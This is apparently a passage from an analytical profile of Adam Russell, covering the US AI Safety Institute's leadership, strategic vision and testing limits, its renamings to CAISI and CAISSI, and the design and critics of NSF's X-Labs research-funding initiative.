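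The institute also had to support the work that President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had given the Commerce Department. The department set up the institute within NIST, its agency for measurement and technical standards. Congress never authorized or funded it, so the department paid for a very small staff with what Reich called "couch change". Stanford lent Reich, a philosopher there, to the government for free. Russell also came on loan and remained director of the AI Division at ISI.

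Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Russell, Reich and three others to the leadership team on April 16, 2024. They joined the director, Elizabeth Kelly, and the chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi. The table lists their duties, as described in the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

| Appointee | Post | Main duties |
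|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Design and run tests of the most advanced models, especially for abilities that could threaten national security |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | Shape the institute's vision and strategy, help carry them out and explain the vision to the public |
| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Coordinate staff and decisions, and oversee operations |
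| Rob Reich | Senior advisor | Lead the institute's work with civil society groups |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | Work with other governments toward common approaches to testing and standards |

Christiano, the technical specialist, had pioneered training language models with human feedback at OpenAI and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He was responsible for testing models, while Russell's job was to help decide the institute's purpose.

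### The strategic vision

According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the institute released its strategic vision on May 21, 2024, as another international AI summit opened in Seoul. ISI says Russell was responsible for developing the vision. According to a notice for *Inside the Guardrails*, a later Tethics & Chill event at which he spoke, "H > AI" guided this work. But the vision was issued as the institute's own statement only five weeks after his appointment, and there is no record of how much of it he wrote.

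The institute started from two premises, that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. The first premise means that safety work does not mainly hold AI back, since people will get little benefit from systems they cannot trust. The second means that developers should support their assurances with evidence that others can check.

The institute then identified a lack of standard metrics for the most advanced AI, underdeveloped methods for testing models and validating the results, and too little coordination within the United States and between countries. Its three goals were to advance the science of AI safety, develop and spread good safety practices, and support the organizations and communities working on the problem. It planned to test advanced models, write guidelines on testing and reducing risk, and do technical research.

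Without standard metrics, safety results from different AI companies are hard to compare. Suppose one company's red team gets dangerous chemical instructions from its model in 2% of 500 attempts, and another company's team succeeds in 6% of 500. The threefold difference may reflect how the models were tested rather than how dangerous they are. The second team may have been chemists with a month to prepare, while the first were contractors with an afternoon. The companies may also have counted different answers as dangerous. Measurement science would standardize these conditions so that another laboratory could repeat the test and get a similar result. Researchers would also have to establish whether the result predicts real harm, because a model may repeat textbook facts without helping anyone make a weapon.

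Reich said company red teaming at the time fell far short of this standard. He compared it to throwing spaghetti at a wall and said each company made up its own version. The institute wanted tests of general abilities and particular dangers that others could replicate, and then a way to combine the results into an overall approach to managing risk.

Few of Russell's statements about measurement as chief vision officer are on record, even though explaining the vision was part of his job. Clearer Thinking released an interview with him in August 2024, while he was in office, but introduced him only as a director at ISI. He probably recorded it months earlier, since he called the Bletchley summit "recent". In the interview, he complained that safety testing relied on red teaming and was "forgetting that human interface element". The institute's first two gaps closely match what he had said after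 Bletchley, but that doesn't show that he wrote them, because Reich and many others also considered AI an immature field.

### The limits of the plan

According to CSIS, the institute's purpose included reducing risks to public safety and individual rights as well as national security, but Reich says its tests dealt chiefly with national security. This was a sensible place for a small staff to start, since the agreement with the companies concerned the same dangers. As a result, though, the institute did little to measure the everyday effects of AI on people, the subject Russell had called "AI in the Wild".

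The tests also depended on the companies' voluntary cooperation. Reich thought the arrangement would last because it benefited them. They could say that their models had been tested independently, and outside tests might reduce their legal liability after a disaster. As far as he knew in March 2025, no company had withdrawn. These benefits are a good reason for companies to agree to testing, but a weaker reason to delay a profitable model after a bad result.

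Reich often worried that people would mistake the institute's tests for a certificate of safety. The staff therefore stressed that they tested for a few specific dangers and did not assess a model's ordinary uses. A model that passed a test for help with biological weapons, for instance, could still give a patient bad medical advice.

The institute's most visible progress was on international coordination. In November 2024, it helped launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, with ten initial members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union. Reich said such a network has to choose between admitting only democracies that share a commitment to human rights and admitting any government willing to share good tests of the most dangerous AI abilities, which would allow China to join. He saw good arguments for both.

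## What has he done since the institute was reorganized?

Russell's posting at the AI Safety Institute ended in January 2025, more than four months before the Trump administration reorganized the office. He had remained director of the AI Division at ISI during the posting, and he returned to that job. Nothing suggests that the reorganization caused his departure.

### From AISI to CAISI to CAISSI

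In late May 2025, the administration planned to keep the word "safety" in the institute's name and leave its responsibilities largely unchanged, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). But on June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the word when he announced that he would turn the institute into the "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). A week earlier, he had said that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, but that "we're not going to regulate it", ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports.

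CAISI became the AI industry's main government contact for testing. It kept the voluntary agreements with developers and the focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. It also took on the duties of assessing AI systems from rival countries, including for backdoors, and opposing what the government considers burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Neither duty was among the goals in the 2024 strategic vision.

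*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which MacKenzie wrote for an advocacy group, presents the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That is a fair description of the testing, but it is less accurate about the institute's relations with the public, because the new list of duties leaves out the civil society groups that Reich had worked with.

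On September 22, 2026, President Trump told the United Nations that US documents would replace "artificial" intelligence with "super" intelligence. A week later he signed an executive order directing federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI", according to Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* The institute was then renamed a second time, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

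NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives neither a date nor a reason for the new name, but journalists were using it by late October. The order is the obvious explanation for the change. The duties on the page are almost the same as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### The testing that continued

The center has kept testing models under all three names. NIST lists evaluations of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, joint work with the UK's AI Security Institute, and an agreement to support testing of AI that the government buys. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a test of the risks a model poses in chemistry. It was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

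The center's staff have also made much the same complaint about AI testing as Russell did after the Bletchley summit. In a post on measurement science, NIST writes that many evaluations do not make clear exactly what they measured, "much less whether the measurements are valid".

In November 2026, the center asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring uplift. Uplift is how much an AI system adds to what people can do without it. Suppose 30 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with a chatbot, and 20 of another 100 complete it with only a search engine. The uplift is ten percentage points, but the margin of error puts the true figure anywhere from about -2 to 22 points, so even a test with 200 volunteers could not establish whether the chatbot helped.

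Such a test measures people using the model, so it comes closer than ordinary red teaming to the "human interface element" that Russell thought was overlooked in safety testing. But there is no sign that he contributed to the draft.

The center's independence is now in doubt. It is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report of November 8 published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' version, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The uplift draft came out 16 days after the AP report, so publication has not stopped completely. But the draft is a guide to testing, and outsiders need test results on particular models to check the government's judgment. The White House also wants American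 AI to dominate the world market, which gives it a reason to dislike bad results about American models.

### From ISI to the National Science Foundation

Russell led ISI's AI Division through 2025. He had also started a podcast there, on the premise that understanding AI might require understanding the people who work on it. He stepped down as director in early 2026 to lead the X-Labs initiative at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the government's main funder of basic research outside medicine. This is another IPA assignment, and his title at ISI is now Distinguished Principal Scientist. His ISI biography does not give the assignment's start date.

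NSF asked for public comments on the idea for X-Labs in December 2025, under the name Tech Labs. In an interview on December 1, 2026 (Ruiz 2026, *A New Model for Science Funding*), Russell credits the idea to Erwin Gianchandani, who heads the NSF directorate responsible for X-Labs. Russell had followed the idea since the early discussions of focused research organizations. These are independent teams that donors, mostly philanthropists so far, set up to build one tool or dataset that a whole field needs.

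### How X-Labs works

NSF announced the X-Labs initiative in May 2026, with up to $1.5 billion to spend over ten years. A typical NSF grant pays a university researcher for a project described in advance, but X-Labs will fund independent, full-time teams. These teams can largely run themselves but will receive money only as they reach agreed milestones. Russell calls this a "bet on teams" rather than on projects. NSF wants the teams to go beyond papers and datasets and produce technology that private investors will pay to develop further.

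The trade magazine R&D World describes three phases.

| Phase | Length | Money for each team | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About nine months | Up to $1.5 million in total | Organizes itself and plans its milestones, budget, management and intellectual property |
| 1 | 24 to 36 months | $10 million to $50 million a year | Carries out the plan, with its senior members working full-time |
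| 2 | 24 to 36 months | $10 million to $50 million a year | Continues the work under the same arrangements |

NSF decides after Phase 0, and again after Phase 1, whether each team may continue. Russell told Ruiz that a team must also make some technical progress in Phase 0, and used a DARPA phrase to describe how much: "from disbelief to doubt".

A team that completes all three phases could receive from about $40 million to about $300 million. The $1.5 billion would therefore pay for about 36 of the cheapest teams or five of the most expensive, before counting money spent on teams that NSF stops along the way.

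The first two topics, announced in May, were scientific instruments for sensing and imaging, and components that link quantum systems. NSF added three more on September 16. One was AI for physical systems, though NSF has since replaced "AI" in the name with "Super Intelligence". The others were "From Sequence to Function", which NSF announced in detail in October, and "Computation at the Limit of Physics", which it detailed in November. NSF has also asked the public to suggest further topics. X-Labs has no results to judge yet. In early December, its page listed no awards, although Phase 0 was supposed to start that month.

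Teams have had to apply without knowing all the terms. Proposals on quantum systems were due on July 24, but NSF had not yet written the criteria for choosing which teams would go on to Phase 1. Officials said they would negotiate ownership of inventions with each team. A procurement official could not say how much of the budget a team could spend on building a laboratory.

It makes sense to negotiate who owns inventions, since a university and a start-up have different needs. The missing criteria are a more serious problem. Russell complained in his 2023 essay about ARPA officials who decided by instinct and found the reasons afterward. NSF has promised to judge the teams by criteria fixed in advance. It can avoid the same complaint if it gives the teams those criteria early in Phase 0, before anyone knows which teams are doing well.

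### Critics and supporters

The best-known critic is Neal Lane, a former NSF director and presidential science adviser. His criticism appeared in the July 2026 Physics World article *National Science Foundation's X-Labs initiative draws fire as 'terrible idea'*. Lane's opposition carries weight because he once ran the agency that now has to make the idea work.

*Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*, a defense of X-Labs from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organization, describes other objections. Pierre Azoulay of MIT, who studies research funding, doubts that government money is the right way to expand independent laboratories. Some people fear that X-Labs will gain at universities' expense. Others worry about accountability, since the teams will have unusual independence at a time when the administration wants more political control over grants.

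In response to the worry about universities, the Federation notes that X-Labs takes up only about 2% of NSF's research budget, and that the money comes from Gianchandani's directorate rather than from the parts of NSF that fund ordinary research projects. NSF therefore did not take funds from those programs, but the directorate could have spent the same money on other work, including work at universities.

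The main argument in favor is that some valuable research does not suit grants. A professor who needs publications has little reason to spend five years building a tool for others. According to the Federation, focused research organizations have already produced the largest map of how drugs interact with their targets in the body and made the large-scale study of proteins 27 times cheaper. It argues that philanthropists cannot afford to fund many more.

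These examples are impressive, but a supporter chose them, and the Federation does not compare them with what the same money would have achieved through grants. It also cites another program in the same directorate, in which $135 million of federal money attracted more than $2 billion in matching commitments. That is evidence that NSF can attract partners to an unfamiliar kind of program, but it is weaker evidence about the science, because funding commitments don't measure research results.

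### Preparing for a future nobody can foresee

Russell gave Ruiz a broader reason for X-Labs. "What's coming with superintelligence is anybody's guess", he said, and nobody knows what the world will look like in five or ten years. An institution designed to do one thing as well as possible may be too specialized to adapt if its designers guess wrong about what they will want from it. He pointed out that living things respond to complexity by trying many things, so he wants the government to have several ways of funding research ready before it knows which it will need.

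"Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, but Russell works at a federal agency, and since September the government's official term for AI of any kind has been "Super Intelligence". He spoke of something "headed your way", which suggests he meant future systems. His argument holds under either meaning because it depends only on the future being hard to predict.

He said that institutions often exist to coordinate people as well as to do research, and he tentatively predicted that new technology might take over some of that coordination. A small team with good AI tools could then do work that now needs a large organization. He asked whether anyone starting today would design an institution the way people did in 1950, the year NSF began.

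Russell's argument assumes that the government cannot create a new funding method as soon as it needs one, and his own career supports this. ARPA-H's first program managers started 22 months after President Biden proposed the agency. The planned start of X-Labs' Phase 0 is a year after the first request for comments, and the large payments come nine months after that. If AI changes research quickly, a two-year delay could be harmful.

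Variety also has a drawback. In the hypothetical example below, the numbers represent the useful results an agency gets from its whole budget.

| How the agency spends its budget | If research stays much as it is | If AI transforms research |
|---|---|---|
| All on grants | 100 | 20 |
| All on independent teams | 60 | 80 |
| Half on each | 80 | 50 |
| 98% on grants, 2% on teams | 99.2 | 21.2 |

On average, grants alone do better than an equal split if the chance of a transformation is below 40%, and teams alone do better if it is above. An equal split is not the best choice in either future. It mainly appeals to someone who wants to avoid a badly wrong choice, because it falls short of the best option by 20 in one future and 30 in the other, while teams alone could fall short by 40 and grants alone by 60.

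The last row is closest to X-Labs. Spending 2% on teams loses almost nothing if research stays the same, but by itself it barely helps if AI transforms research. It is valuable because the agency learns how to run such teams and could then quickly move much more money to them. Russell's argument is therefore a good one for a small program, but it would need actual results to justify a large one.

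X-Labs may also add less variety than it seems to. The teams will study different subjects, but they all depend on one directorate and are all supposed to end with something private investors want, so a collapse in investment could hurt every team at once.

The comparison with biology leaves out natural selection, which removes most variations. NSF can stop a team that misses its milestones, but those decisions will not show whether X-Labs as a whole works better than grants. NSF could test this by following the teams it narrowly rejects and comparing what they achieve under other funding with what the X-Labs teams achieve. Even that comparison might not give a clear answer, because there will be perhaps a few dozen teams at most and their technology will take years to prove useful.
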